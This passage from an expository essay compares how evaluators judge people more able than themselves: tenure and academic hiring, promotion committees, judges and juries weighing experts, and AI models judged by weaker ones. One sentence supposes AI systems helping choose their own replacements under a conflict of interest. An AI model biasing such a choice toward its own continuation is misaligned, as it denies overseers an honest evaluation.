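Lotteries could, however, supply some of the evidence that the NIH studies lack. The winners are a random sample of everyone in the draw, so their later work would show whether reviewers' scores predicted anything within that group, without officials' exceptions distorting the comparison. Comparing winners with losers would also show how much the money had helped. Funders would need to keep the original scores and follow both groups for several years.

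## Do academics appoint and promote people better than themselves?

Professors who appoint a colleague may be choosing someone who will outshine them, compete with them for money and students, or even replace them, whereas the members of a grant panel keep their own jobs whichever application they fund. So even a committee that can recognise the best candidate may have reasons not to want her. Economists have mostly studied these reasons with models, but they have also studied real choices in Spain and Italy, where ministries chose the members of promotion committees by lottery.

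### Why a professor might vote for the weaker candidate

Carmichael (1988), in *Incentives in Academics*, argued that universities need tenure to make professors willing to hire the best candidates. A professor with tenure has a permanent post, which the university can end only for a serious reason. The argument has four steps:

1. **Only insiders can judge.** Academic knowledge is so specialised that a university's administrators can't tell which young chemist is the most promising. They have to ask the chemists they already employ. *The economic justification for academic tenure* (2007) contrasts this with a sports team, whose managers can spot new talent without asking the players.
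2. **Dismissals give insiders a reason to choose badly.** Suppose a department of five hires a sixth member, and the university will keep the best five of the six. The weakest of the original five keeps her job only if the recruit is worse than she is. The second weakest is safe this time, but if a strong recruit pushes out the weakest member, she will be at the bottom next time.
3. **The university can't catch them.** If its administrators could tell that the department had recommended a poor candidate, they wouldn't have needed the recommendation.
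4. **Tenure removes the reason.** Once the university promises not to dismiss established professors for being the weakest, they can recommend someone better than themselves without risking their jobs.

To get honest recommendations, the university keeps some professors it would rather dismiss. Carmichael thought the model also fitted other university practices, such as buying out professors' contracts and closing whole departments when money runs short. Both fit well, because a professor who leaves with a generous payment loses little when a better colleague arrives, and if the whole department closes, nobody can save her own job by having recommended weak candidates.

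The model extends to other organisations whose members help choose new members. A similar conflict could arise if AI systems helped choose their own replacements.

### Does it take a job for life?

*Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection* (2010), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, presents Carmichael's argument as the most persuasive one for tenure. A reply on the same blog, *Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection Reconsidered*, raises three objections.

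First, guaranteed contracts of about ten years would weaken the temptation to hire badly, but they may not remove most of it, because a strong recruit may still be there when the contract comes up for renewal. A professor who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would give losing her job in ten years about 61 per cent of the weight of losing it today. Halfway through the contract, that figure would rise to 78 per cent.

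Second, academics care about prestige, and a department that hires badly will lose it. But the whole department shares the prestige that a brilliant recruit brings, while most of the harm falls on the member she displaces. Prestige motivates good hiring better when people's jobs are safe. It may be essential to Carmichael's argument, because tenure only removes a reason to hire badly, and academics still need a reason to hire well.

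Third, administrators could consult experts at other universities, as they already do when they ask outside reviewers about a candidate for tenure. Outsiders don't fear for their jobs, but they have friends and former students, and the Spanish evidence below shows how much such connections can matter.

Tenure protects professors from dismissal, so they have less to lose from a better colleague, but they may still resist strong recruits. Universities reward good work with pay rises, research grants and lighter teaching loads, and a strong recruit will compete for all of these.

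The history of tenure also fits the model poorly. If universities adopted tenure so that professors would choose colleagues honestly, professors should have been making the choices. *Faculty Privilege* (Masten, 2024) shows that at most American institutions they weren't. By the early 1970s, about 95 per cent of academic staff worked at institutions with a tenure system, but in a 1970 survey, administrators had the final say over appointments, promotions and dismissals at between two thirds and three quarters of institutions. By 2001, professors held authority over appointments and tenure at just under 70 per cent of institutions. Administrators who kept the final say may still have relied on professors' advice, so Carmichael's problem could have existed earlier, but it probably wasn't the main reason tenure spread.

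Masten also estimated whether letting professors choose their colleagues improved research. In 1970, it seems to have increased publications at the institutions that let professors choose, but it would have reduced them at those that didn't. For 2001, he found no effect. Giving the choice to the people who know most therefore doesn't seem to help everywhere, perhaps because some departments have few members who are active in research.

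In *The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts in Academic Employment*, Cater, Lew and Pivato ask why American universities have moved away from tenure if it solves such an important problem. The share of academic staff who had tenure or could earn it fell from 57 per cent in 1975 to 31 per cent in 2007. Cater and his co-authors explain tenure without reference to hiring. A professor's past research attracts students for years, so a university can still profit from employing her after she stops publishing. It therefore makes sense to demand strong research from newcomers, who have no record yet, and to require no more from professors who have already met that standard.

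### Managers who fear their subordinates

Masten also objects that managers in ordinary companies have reason to fear able recruits too, yet companies rarely offer jobs for life. One explanation, from Friebel and Raith (2004) in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, is that companies can instead protect managers by making it hard for subordinates to go over their heads.

In their model, a company's owner appoints a manager, who then recruits a worker. The manager and the worker are each either good or bad at the job. The owner can't see which, but she sees whether their joint project succeeds. A good worker under a bad manager will try to tell the owner, and if the message gets through, the owner fires the manager and promotes the worker. Otherwise, the owner keeps the manager if the project succeeds and replaces him if it fails.

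A bad manager thus needs a good worker to make the project succeed, but he also has reason to fear her. Suppose that his project has a 40 per cent chance of success with a good worker and a 20 per cent chance with a bad one:

| Chance that a good worker's message reaches the owner | Bad manager's chance of keeping his job with a good worker | With a bad worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
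| 75% | 10% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% |

When messages get through more than half the time, he is safer with a bad worker. Friebel and Raith's 2001 draft gives the general condition. If *φ* is the chance that a message gets through, a bad worker makes him safer when:

*φ* > 1 − (chance of success with a bad worker) / (chance of success with a good worker)

A good manager has no such worry, because in this model no worker can be better than he is. He also gains more from a good worker's help. Good managers therefore try harder to recruit good workers than bad managers do, even though both can recognise them equally well.

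The owner may do better by ignoring workers' complaints about their managers. She will discover fewer bad managers, but the managers who remain will recruit better people. She could also promise severance pay to managers who lose their jobs because of such complaints, much as universities buy out contracts.

Universities can't easily use the first remedy, blocking messages, because anyone can look up what a junior and a senior professor have published. Friebel and Raith suggest that tenure may be the only feasible solution there, despite its drawbacks. In their model, a guaranteed job also weakens a manager's reasons to recruit well, because he no longer needs the project to succeed.

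The paper contains no data on whom managers hired. Friebel and Raith support the model mainly with management textbooks, which warn that managers resent subordinates who bypass them, and with a survey of 305 firms, only 9 per cent of which asked employees to rate their bosses. The evidence is consistent with managers fearing replacement, but they may dislike being bypassed for many other reasons.

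### Favouring people like oneself

Evaluators can also pass over the best candidate without fearing her or meaning any harm. Psychologists use the term self-image bias for people's tendency to give more weight to the qualities they are strong in. *Self-image Bias and Lost Talent* (Siniscalchi and Veronesi, 2020) models how this bias affects a profession over several generations.

For example, suppose theory and data analysis are equally valuable in some field. Ana scores 6 out of 10 for theory and 9 for data, and Ben scores 8 for theory and 5 for data. Ana is better overall, by 15 points to 13. But an evaluator who is good at theory might give theory 70 per cent of the weight. She would then score Ana at 6.9 and Ben at 7.1, and appoint Ben.

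When Ben later judges candidates, he will favour theorists too. People who are good with data will get in only if they are also good at theory. Because these people resemble the existing members, they will do little to change the committee's taste, so the bias can continue after everyone who started it has left.

Siniscalchi and Veronesi use the model to explain why one group can dominate a profession for so long. They assume two groups, such as men and women, who are equally productive on average but differ slightly in their typical strengths. If the profession begins with more men, its evaluators will tend to favour strengths more common among men. Men will then stay in the majority, even if the evaluators never consider anyone's sex.

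In the model in *Self-image Bias and Lost Talent*, mentoring makes the groups' numbers more equal but causes the profession to lose more talent from the smaller group. This is probably because mentors teach young researchers to resemble them. Affirmative action in the model reduces both the imbalance and the loss of talent. Siniscalchi and Veronesi's 2026 version adds that the model matches several observed patterns, including larger imbalances at top institutions and higher average quality among the women who get in. Other explanations, such as plain discrimination, could produce some of the same patterns.

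There is more direct evidence that similarity matters. According to a Bocconi University summary, candidates are significantly more likely to win academic posts when their research interests are closer to those of committee members. In some cases, this closeness counted for more than publications in highly respected journals. Men and women were equally similar to their committees on average, but men were more likely to closely match at least one member. Preferring similar candidates is not always a mistake, since a department may reasonably want someone who works on its own topics.

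### When your supervisor is on the committee

From 2002 to 2006, anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor at a Spanish public university first had to pass a national competition. Officials chose each seven-member committee by drawing numbered balls from a drum. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) used these draws in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* to measure how much knowing an evaluator helps a candidate.

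Connected candidates may be better, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading. But if two candidates each had a former supervisor in the lottery for committee seats, and only one supervisor was drawn, luck alone decided which candidate had a connection on the committee. The details below come from Zinovyeva and Bagues's 2012 working paper, which covers 967 competitions and about 32,000 applications, of which about 11 per cent succeeded.

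| Connection on the committee | Increase in the chance of promotion | Later research of those promoted, compared with other promoted candidates |
|---|---|---|
| PhD supervisor or co-author | 9 percentage points | Worse |
| Colleague from the same university | 4 points | Worse |
| Weaker tie, such as having examined the candidate's thesis | 2 points | Better |

Being one standard deviation better than other candidates on all four of the study's research measures was worth about 7 points, and having a supervisor or co-author on the committee was worth slightly more. Evaluators could withdraw if they had a close personal connection to a candidate, but only 22 of the 832 who drew one of their own PhD students did so.

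The last column of the table helps to show whether supervisors supported their former students out of knowledge or favouritism. If supervisors had known of hidden promise, these students should have done at least as well afterwards as other promoted candidates. But they published less, or less successfully, in the years before the competition and in the five years after it. Supervisors may have known about other virtues, such as skill in teaching or willingness to help colleagues, but Zinovyeva and Bagues doubt that these could explain such a large advantage.

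Evaluators with weaker ties to candidates seem to have known something useful about them. New associate professors who had such a tie to a committee member later produced research that was 0.25 standard deviations better, though the advantage was only marginally significant across both ranks. As on Li's NIH panels, knowing a candidate gave evaluators useful information but also biased them, and in Spain the bias outweighed the information when the tie was close.

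Zinovyeva and Bagues split evaluators in half by the quality of the evaluators' own research and found that the stronger researchers favoured candidates they had connections to about as much as the weaker ones did.

### Do better researchers choose better?

Italy introduced a similar system in 2012. Researchers who want a promotion must first win a national qualification from a committee of five professors in their field, four of whom must vote in favour. Committee members are drawn at random from volunteers with good enough publication records, so some committees have stronger researchers than others by chance.

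In most cases, the candidates were probably less capable than the people judging them. Professors in the pool had published about 60 works each in the previous ten years, while first-round candidates had published about 45. But the best candidates must have been stronger researchers than some of their judges.

Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2018), in *A Walk on the Wild Side*, examined how committees treated papers in "predatory" journals, which claim to review papers but will publish almost anything for a fee. About 5 per cent of the 46,000 candidates had published in journals on the librarian Jeffrey Beall's blacklist. These candidates were 3.5 percentage points less likely to qualify than others with similar CVs. But their chances rose by about 7 points relative to other candidates when the committee's research record was one standard deviation weaker, enough to cancel the usual penalty.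 In business and economics, the rise was 29 points.

Weaker researchers may not have known which journals were bad. When Bagues and his co-authors surveyed people who had published in the blacklisted journals, only 10 per cent had heard of the blacklist. The Italian evaluation agency made things worse by giving science committees a count of each candidate's papers in indexed journals. Scopus, one of the indexes it used, included many journals from Beall's list. An evaluator who couldn't judge the journals could easily have relied on that count.

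The blacklist was imperfect, and some authors described careful reviewing at journals on it. Surveyed authors reported irregular practices at a little over a third of the journals, though this is probably an underestimate. Some lenient committees may therefore have been right about particular papers. The study didn't follow candidates' later careers, so it can't show that the lenient committees promoted worse researchers.

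Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, did follow them, for about ten years. They measured evaluators by the number of articles they had published in high-impact journals. Replacing an average committee member with one who was one standard deviation better published had several effects:

- Candidates' chances of qualifying fell by 1.5 percentage points, from 37 per cent.
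- The committee gave more weight to the impact of candidates' papers and less to their number.
- Those who qualified as associate professors were about 1 percentage point more likely to become full professors within ten years, compared with 17 per cent normally.
- Candidates who qualified went on to get more citations, and those who were rejected got fewer.

The last result matters most because it implies that the better-published evaluators ranked candidates more accurately, at least as citations measure quality. If they had only set a higher standard, they would have rejected more good candidates, and the average quality of those rejected would have gone up, but it went down. The difference remained after Makany and Zinovyeva controlled for candidates' past productivity, so these evaluators weren't just reading the publication lists more carefully.

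Evaluators who happened to serve with stronger researchers also improved, adopting similar standards and writing longer, more detailed reports. Some evidence suggests that the first strong researcher on a committee makes more difference than later ones. If so, a less expert committee could gain a lot by adding one very good member.

The evaluators and the criterion may share a bias. People who publish in high-impact journals may like the kind of work that gets cited, and later committees that share their taste may promote the same people. The effects are modest, though they come from changing only one of five members. Everyone in the evaluator pool had met a minimum standard, so the study can't show how people with no research record would have chosen.

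### What happens to research after tenure

Another way to judge a promotion is by what the person does next. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), Tripodi and colleagues combined seven large data sources to follow American academics before and after they got tenure. Researchers in the laboratory sciences generally kept publishing at the same rate, while those in other fields tended to publish less. People did more novel work after tenure, but a smaller share of their papers became hits. Nearly all continued at least one earlier line of research, and more than half also started a new one.

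These findings show what people do once their jobs are secure, which is relevant to a weakness in Carmichael's model. Cater and colleagues criticise the model for assuming that a professor's expected output stays constant throughout her career. If output falls, keeping older professors costs more than the model implies. In a 1989 survey that Cater and colleagues cite, 5 per cent of tenured staff at institutions that award doctorates, and 36 per cent at those that don't, reported no current research and no publications in the previous two years.

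However, a fall in output doesn't show that the committee chose the wrong person. Part of the fall is probably regression to the mean, because committees grant tenure to people with unusually good recent records, some of whom were lucky. It could also come from age, weaker incentives or a deliberate choice to take more risks. Carmichael's case for tenure depends on whom tenured professors are willing to hire, not on their own output.

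Steady output is equally inconclusive. A productive chemist may owe much of her success to the good laboratory that came with the job, and the person who was turned down might have done as well with it. Tripodi and colleagues leave the study of those who did not get tenure to future research, so nobody can tell from their data whether committees picked the better candidates.

### Do second-rate people hire third-rate people?

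According to an old saying, first-rate people hire first-rate people, while second-rate people hire third-rate ones. This implies both that better people choose better candidates and that mediocre people choose candidates worse than themselves.

The Italian evidence supports the first claim, although the differences are small. In Spain, better researchers favoured their friends as much as anyone else did.

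The second claim is much harder to believe if the evaluator is trying to choose well. By the calculation in the first section, an evaluator who is exactly as able as the average applicant, and whose judgment has a validity of only 0.2, will still choose someone better than herself from ten applicants about 62 per cent of the time. If another evaluator has perfect judgment but is two standard deviations above the average applicant, the chance that any of the ten is better than her is only about 21 per cent. Second-rate people will therefore usually hire someone more able than themselves, while first-rate people will usually hire someone less able because few better people apply.

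Second-rate people would regularly hire third-rate ones only if something biased their choices toward weaker candidates. They might share the weaker candidates' mistakes, as in the matching model, or they might want to avoid being outshone. Carmichael, and Friebel and Raith, explain when people would want to avoid being outshone, but the Spanish and Italian studies can't test how common that motive is, because the evaluators were mostly professors with secure posts, judging people from all over the country who would seldom threaten their jobs.

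The Italian study suggests that good and bad choices can reinforce themselves, because candidates whom stronger committees approved were more likely to join the pool of evaluators later. But evaluators had to judge hundreds of people, which reduced their output by about a fifth of a typical year's publications. Serving also made them less likely to volunteer again, and this effect was nearly twice as large for researchers one standard deviation above the pool's average. A profession can therefore lose its best judges because they prefer to spend the time on research. The share of eligible professors who volunteered fell from about half in 2012 to 35 per cent in 2021.

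## How do judges and juries choose between expert witnesses?

Unlike a professor who may fear the best candidate for a post, a juror loses nothing by believing the better of two expert witnesses. But jurors usually know far less about the subject than either expert, and both experts are working for a side that wants to win. In the United States, each side normally finds, pays and prepares its own experts. A judge decides which of them may testify, and a jury, or the judge in a trial without one, decides whom to believe.

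Judges and juries often have to choose between opposing experts. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 civil trials in which 86 per cent had expert testimony, with an average of nearly four experts per trial. In 57 per cent of the trials, opposing experts came from the same general field, so jurors couldn't choose between them by deciding which field was relevant.

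### Which experts may testify

US courts have used three main tests for screening expert testimony.

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector. It held that scientific evidence is admissible only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method behind it. A judge can apply this general acceptance test without understanding why scientists accept or reject a method, but she has to decide which scientists to count. If she asks only handwriting examiners about handwriting analysis, they will probably say it works. The test can also exclude sound methods that are too new to have won acceptance. Some states still use it.

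**The judge as gatekeeper (1993).** In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, families blamed a drug for morning sickness for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court held that federal judges must themselves decide whether scientific testimony is reliable and relevant. It suggested several things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and so show that it is false if it is (falsifiability);
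- whether other scientists have reviewed the work before publication;
- how often the technique gives wrong results, and whether there are standards for using it;
- whether the scientific community generally accepts it.

The list was not meant to be complete. The Court told judges to focus on an expert's "principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate" (quoted by the Manhattan Institute). In 1999 it extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, scientific or not.

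Federal Rule of Evidence 702, as amended in December 2023, requires the side offering an expert to show the judge that four things are more likely than not: the testimony will help the jury, it is based on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh. The amendment clarifies that the judge must first decide whether they are met.

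Under *Frye*, the judge relies on other experts' opinion of the expert's method, which is one of Goldman's five sources of evidence. Under *Daubert*, she still considers that opinion but must also examine the method herself, which is closer to the kind of examination Socrates thought only a doctor could give another doctor.

Courts became stricter after *Daubert*. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* describes Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill's 2001 study of published judicial opinions. The chance that an expert's reliability would come up rose from between 68 and 71 per cent in the four years before the decision to between 76 and 89 per cent in the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find experts unreliable, but the study can't show whether they were excluding the right ones.

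### Can judges apply the tests?

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges. Most supported the gatekeeping role, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates as clearly. They did much better on peer review and general acceptance, the two factors that let a judge rely on what scientists have already decided.

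A telephone interview is a harsher test than a real case, where a judge has written arguments from both sides and time to read them. It would be more worrying if judges also failed to notice flaws in a study they had in front of them.

Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested this. Judges read about a psychologist who wanted to testify in a sexual harassment case. She had studied how sexually suggestive material affected men's behaviour towards women at work. Some judges read about a sound version of her study. Others read about one of three flawed versions:

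- one had no control group, so there was nobody to compare the men with;
- one had a confound, meaning that something besides the material differed between the groups and could have caused the result;
- one left room for the experimenter's expectations to influence the men's behaviour.

Seventeen per cent of the judges said they would admit the testimony. Neither the quality of the study nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal made a difference. Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher and the confounded study lower than untrained judges did, but training did not help them judge the studies with the other two flaws.

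These judges were strict, since more than four in five would have excluded even the sound study. Strictness helps only if judges reject unsound studies at a higher rate than sound ones. Suppose half of the studies that experts want to present are sound. If a judge admits 17 per cent of both the sound and the unsound studies, the jury hears fewer studies, but still only half of them are sound. If a judge admits 30 per cent of the sound studies and 10 per cent of the unsound ones, 75 per cent of what the jury hears is sound.

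So few judges admitted any version of the testimony that the experiment could have missed a modest effect of quality, and some may have rejected it because they thought a jury didn't need it. But a later experiment with more lenient judges had a similar result. Judges were likely to admit the testimony of an expert who had measured a student's intelligence, whether the test was reliable or unreliable. Margaret Bull Kovera, who worked on both experiments, describes the later one in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

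The judges in the 2000 experiment seem to have wanted good science. Their decisions correlated with how valid they *thought* the study was, so the main problem was that they judged validity poorly. Their decisions also correlated with how well they expected jurors, cross-examination and opposing experts to deal with flaws. A judge who trusts these safeguards has less reason to worry about admitting a bad study.

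The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 makes clear that judges must decide whether expert testimony is reliable enough to admit, a question some had been leaving to juries. This will make verdicts more accurate only if judges assess reliability better than jurors do.

### What jurors do when they can't follow

In the experiments Kovera reviewed, psychologists' testimony about eyewitnesses, domestic violence and delayed reports of sexual abuse all changed mock jurors' verdicts or beliefs in the expected direction. But the jurors missed the same research flaws judges had missed, including confounds and the lack of a control group.

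Cooper and colleagues studied what jurors rely on when expert testimony is too hard to understand. They recruited 54 people around Princeton, New Jersey, a third of whom had served on real juries. Each watched an hour-long video of a fictional trial, based on real ones, in which a man blamed his cancer on exposure at work to industrial chemicals called PCBs. His expert was a professor of biochemistry, and the defending company's was a professor of epidemiology.

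The researchers gave the man's expert either outstanding or more modest credentials, and had him speak either plainly or in jargon. In the plain version he said that PCBs had caused liver disease in animals, and in the jargon version he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions contained the same information.

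The expert witness's credentials had little effect on how persuasive he was when he spoke plainly, but when he used jargon, people found him more persuasive if his credentials were outstanding.

Relying on credentials is sensible when you can't judge anything else. But both versions of the witness were professors, and a difference in prestige between two professors is weak evidence of which one is right. In Burgman's workshops, status hardly predicted who would answer correctly. The result also gives lawyers a bad incentive, because the side whose expert has the more impressive career may do better if nobody can follow his testimony.

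The experiment was small, with 12 to 16 people in each condition. They heard no cross-examination and, unlike real jurors, gave their verdicts without discussing the case. Discussion could help a lot if one juror knew why a study needs a control group, since she could explain it to the other eleven. One person might be enough, as in the groups that solved the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick.

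Lawyers often keep people with relevant knowledge off juries by using peremptory challenges, which let them dismiss a potential juror without giving a reason. Courts also excuse some educated people because of their jobs. Cooper and colleagues cite research showing that jurors in long civil trials were less likely than those in short trials to have been to college or to know anything about the issues. These exclusions make the capability gap between jurors and expert witnesses wider than it would be if courts picked jurors purely by lot.

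### A convincing manner

Jurors can also judge an expert by demeanour. Courts have traditionally trusted them to judge ordinary witnesses this way, on the theory that a liar may hesitate or look uncomfortable. Scott Brewer, the legal scholar whom Goldman cites, argued in 1998 that demeanour is a particularly poor guide to experts, because lawyers look for experts who come across well, pay them accordingly and rehearse their testimony with them.

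Suppose that, without any such market, 80 per cent of experts with sound opinions and 40 per cent of those with unsound ones would seem convincing. A convincing manner would then double the odds that an expert was right. If lawyers hire and coach experts until 95 per cent of both groups seem convincing, the jury can learn nothing from a convincing manner. It could even be evidence against an expert, since a side with weak science has more reason to spend money on presentation.

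Brewer thought that people who don't understand a science can't choose between competing scientific experts for good reasons, whether they go by demeanour, credentials or their own attempt to follow the argument. Their choice may be correct, but he thought it would still be arbitrary, and so unfair to the losing side. He wanted the person who decides such a case to be competent in both the law and the science.

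The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research body, had also warned in its *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (1994) that when experts conflict on matters nobody else in the courtroom fully understands, "courts may not be competent to make reasoned and principled decisions".

I think "arbitrary" goes too far as a description of every case.

When Cooper's jurors could follow the testimony, they relied mainly on its content, so some of the gap that worried Brewer comes from how experts speak.

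### Experts who know who hired them

Jurors also have to judge whether an expert is being honest, or at least impartial. *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* points out that complaints about partisan experts go back more than a century. When two hired experts disagree in a real case, it is hard to know why. Each may have adopted the client's view, or each side may have looked for an expert who already held it.

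Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated these explanations with an experiment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored the offenders on two widely used scales for assessing the risk of reoffending. The experts were experienced, and the researchers had offered them a two-day workshop on the scales in exchange for taking part, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

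Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a difference that large means a random prosecution expert would give an offender a higher score than a random defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much greater on the more subjective of the two scales.

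These experts may not have noticed they were taking sides. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being hired can make an expert feel part of a team, and she may then unconsciously give more weight to evidence that supports her side. A jury would find a sincere expert with this bias harder to detect than a liar.

In real cases, lawyers can also shop around for experts, which the experiment deliberately ruled out. Suppose experts' honest opinions about a case follow a normal distribution. If each side consults three experts and calls the one whose opinion suits it best, the two witnesses' opinions will be about 1.7 standard deviations apart on average. That is twice the largest difference Murrie found, even though every expert gave an honest opinion.

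If both sides search equally hard, a jury could take the midpoint between the two witnesses' views and end up near the average expert's view. If one side can afford to consult ten experts and the other only one, the midpoint moves about 0.77 standard deviations towards the richer side. The jury usually doesn't know how many experts each side consulted. It can learn that both witnesses are being paid, but that gives it no reason to prefer either.

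### Cross-examination and opposing experts

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to protect juries from bad science that the judge had admitted. Researchers have since tested cross-examination and opposing evidence on mock jurors.

Cross-examination by a lawyer who understood the science helped jurors recognise that a study lacked a control group. It didn't help them recognise that a study failed to measure what it was supposed to, or that a psychological test was unreliable. A missing control group may be easier to expose because a lawyer can do it with one simple question ("Compared with whom?").

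Lawyers first have to notice the flaw. When Kovera and two colleagues gave lawyers the materials from the harassment case, 95 per cent said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, however good the study was. They rarely planned to ask about the flaws, and they questioned the validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. An objection from a lawyer who objects to everything doesn't help the judge tell whether a study is flawed.

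In two studies that Kovera describes for the Association for Psychological Science, hearing an opposing expert made jurors doubt both experts, whether or not the first expert's research was sound. In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that her claim is more likely than not to be true, so she loses if jurors disregard both experts and have little else to go on. A defendant with a weak scientific case can therefore benefit from an expert who only confuses the jurors.

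An opposing expert did help in one experiment, where he used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws and explain why these undermined the other expert's conclusions. Like Feynman with the iced water, he gave jurors something they could check for themselves, so they no longer had to decide whose word to take.

### Experts chosen by the court

A judge can avoid the bias of hired experts by appointing a neutral one. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows federal judges to do this, and either side may cross-examine the appointed expert. Judges seldom use this power. In a survey the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about a fifth of the federal judges who responded had ever appointed an expert. Many judges prefer to leave the evidence to the two sides, and by the time they realise they need help, it may be too late to find someone.

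The best-known example comes from lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In 1996, federal judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists from different fields to assess whether implants caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. They reported in 1998 that the evidence did not support a link, and a committee of the US Institute of Medicine reached the same conclusion the next year. Their agreement is encouraging, but this is one case, and few are large enough to justify two years of work.

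Court appointment deals with who pays the expert, but the judge still has to choose one. She may need advice from other experts to do that, and she would then have to choose those experts too, the same regress that affects credentials. If scientists are divided, her choice may also decide the case, because jurors could easily mistake one camp's opinion for the field's neutral view. A panel of several experts reduces this risk but costs more.

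### Experts questioned together

Australian courts and tribunals often use concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". Details vary, but it usually works like this:

1. Before the hearing, the experts meet without the lawyers and write a joint report that lists where they agree, where they disagree and why.
2. At the hearing, they give evidence at the same time, sitting together.
3. The judge goes through the disagreements one by one. Each expert explains her view, comments on the others' answers and can question them directly.
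4. The lawyers can then ask their own questions.

The joint report leaves a less expert judge with fewer points to choose on. In the discussion, each expert faces someone who can catch her mistakes and reply at once instead of hours or days later. Hardwig thought that equals expose one another's bias in a way laypeople can't, and concurrent evidence lets a judge watch them do it. Researchers who have AI models debate in front of a weaker judge rely on a similar idea.

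Most of the evidence that concurrent testimony works, with opposing experts testifying together, comes from participants' opinions. In an evaluation that Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal published in 2005, most of the tribunal members who had used the procedure thought it made experts easier to compare. But easier comparisons don't necessarily lead to more accurate decisions, and nobody has a list of correct verdicts to check the decisions against. The two sides still usually choose the experts, and a forceful speaker may be more persuasive than a more careful one. Judges also mostly use the procedure when sitting without juries, so it is unclear how well it would work for jurors.

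Concurrent evidence and court appointment solve different problems, and a court could use both. The best-supported remedy for juries is a more modest one, which is for experts to speak plainly and show jurors exactly where the other side's reasoning fails. Even that support comes from a few small mock-trial experiments.

### When the expert is a machine

Software, which can't be cross-examined, now produces opinions that a court would otherwise get from an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* repeats the rule-makers' example of an AI model's report that a doctor missed a diagnosis. If a human expert relies on such a report, Rule 702 applies to her testimony. But if someone who only operated the program presents its output without knowing how it works, Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply.

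The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. According to the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the first draft would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness, except for the output of basic scientific instruments. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

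Some commenters saw no problem that needed a rule yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that courts were already receiving such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

They also disagreed about whether AI evidence should always need a human expert to vouch for it. Some thought unbiased tests of a system's accuracy could be enough. A good track record on cases like the one in court may be better evidence than an explanation from an expert who only partly understands the system, but the judge would have to be able to tell whether the test cases were similar enough.

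In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to recommend the rule for now and revised it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" and requires reasonable notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

Rule 707 is not in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the committee met again on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are a separate problem. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

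## How well do people and weaker AI models judge stronger AI models?

Researchers who study AI models can give evaluators and candidates the same questions and measure the gap in ability between them. A court can seldom measure that gap between a jury and an expert witness. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested people and GPT-5-mini on 952 questions about science, general facts, long texts and deception. The majority answer of three people was right 49.9 per cent of the time, while GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, was right 68.9 per cent of the time. Researchers can also create a gap by having a weaker AI model judge a stronger one.

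A user relying on an AI model's answer has to judge whether that answer is right, while a company choosing between models has to judge which is better overall. The company can tolerate much more error in each judgment, because Condorcet's jury theorem applies to one evaluator's independent comparisons as well as to voters. An evaluator who prefers the better model's answer only 55 per cent of the time will still favour that model overall about 84 per cent of the time after 101 questions. But if the weaker model's appealing style lowers the 55 per cent to 45, asking more questions makes the wrong choice more likely.

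### Judging a model by work it got right

Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Once several models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated and the scores no longer separate them. But two pupils can both get full marks and still show in their working that one is the better mathematician. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether AI judges can use the working of AI models in this way:

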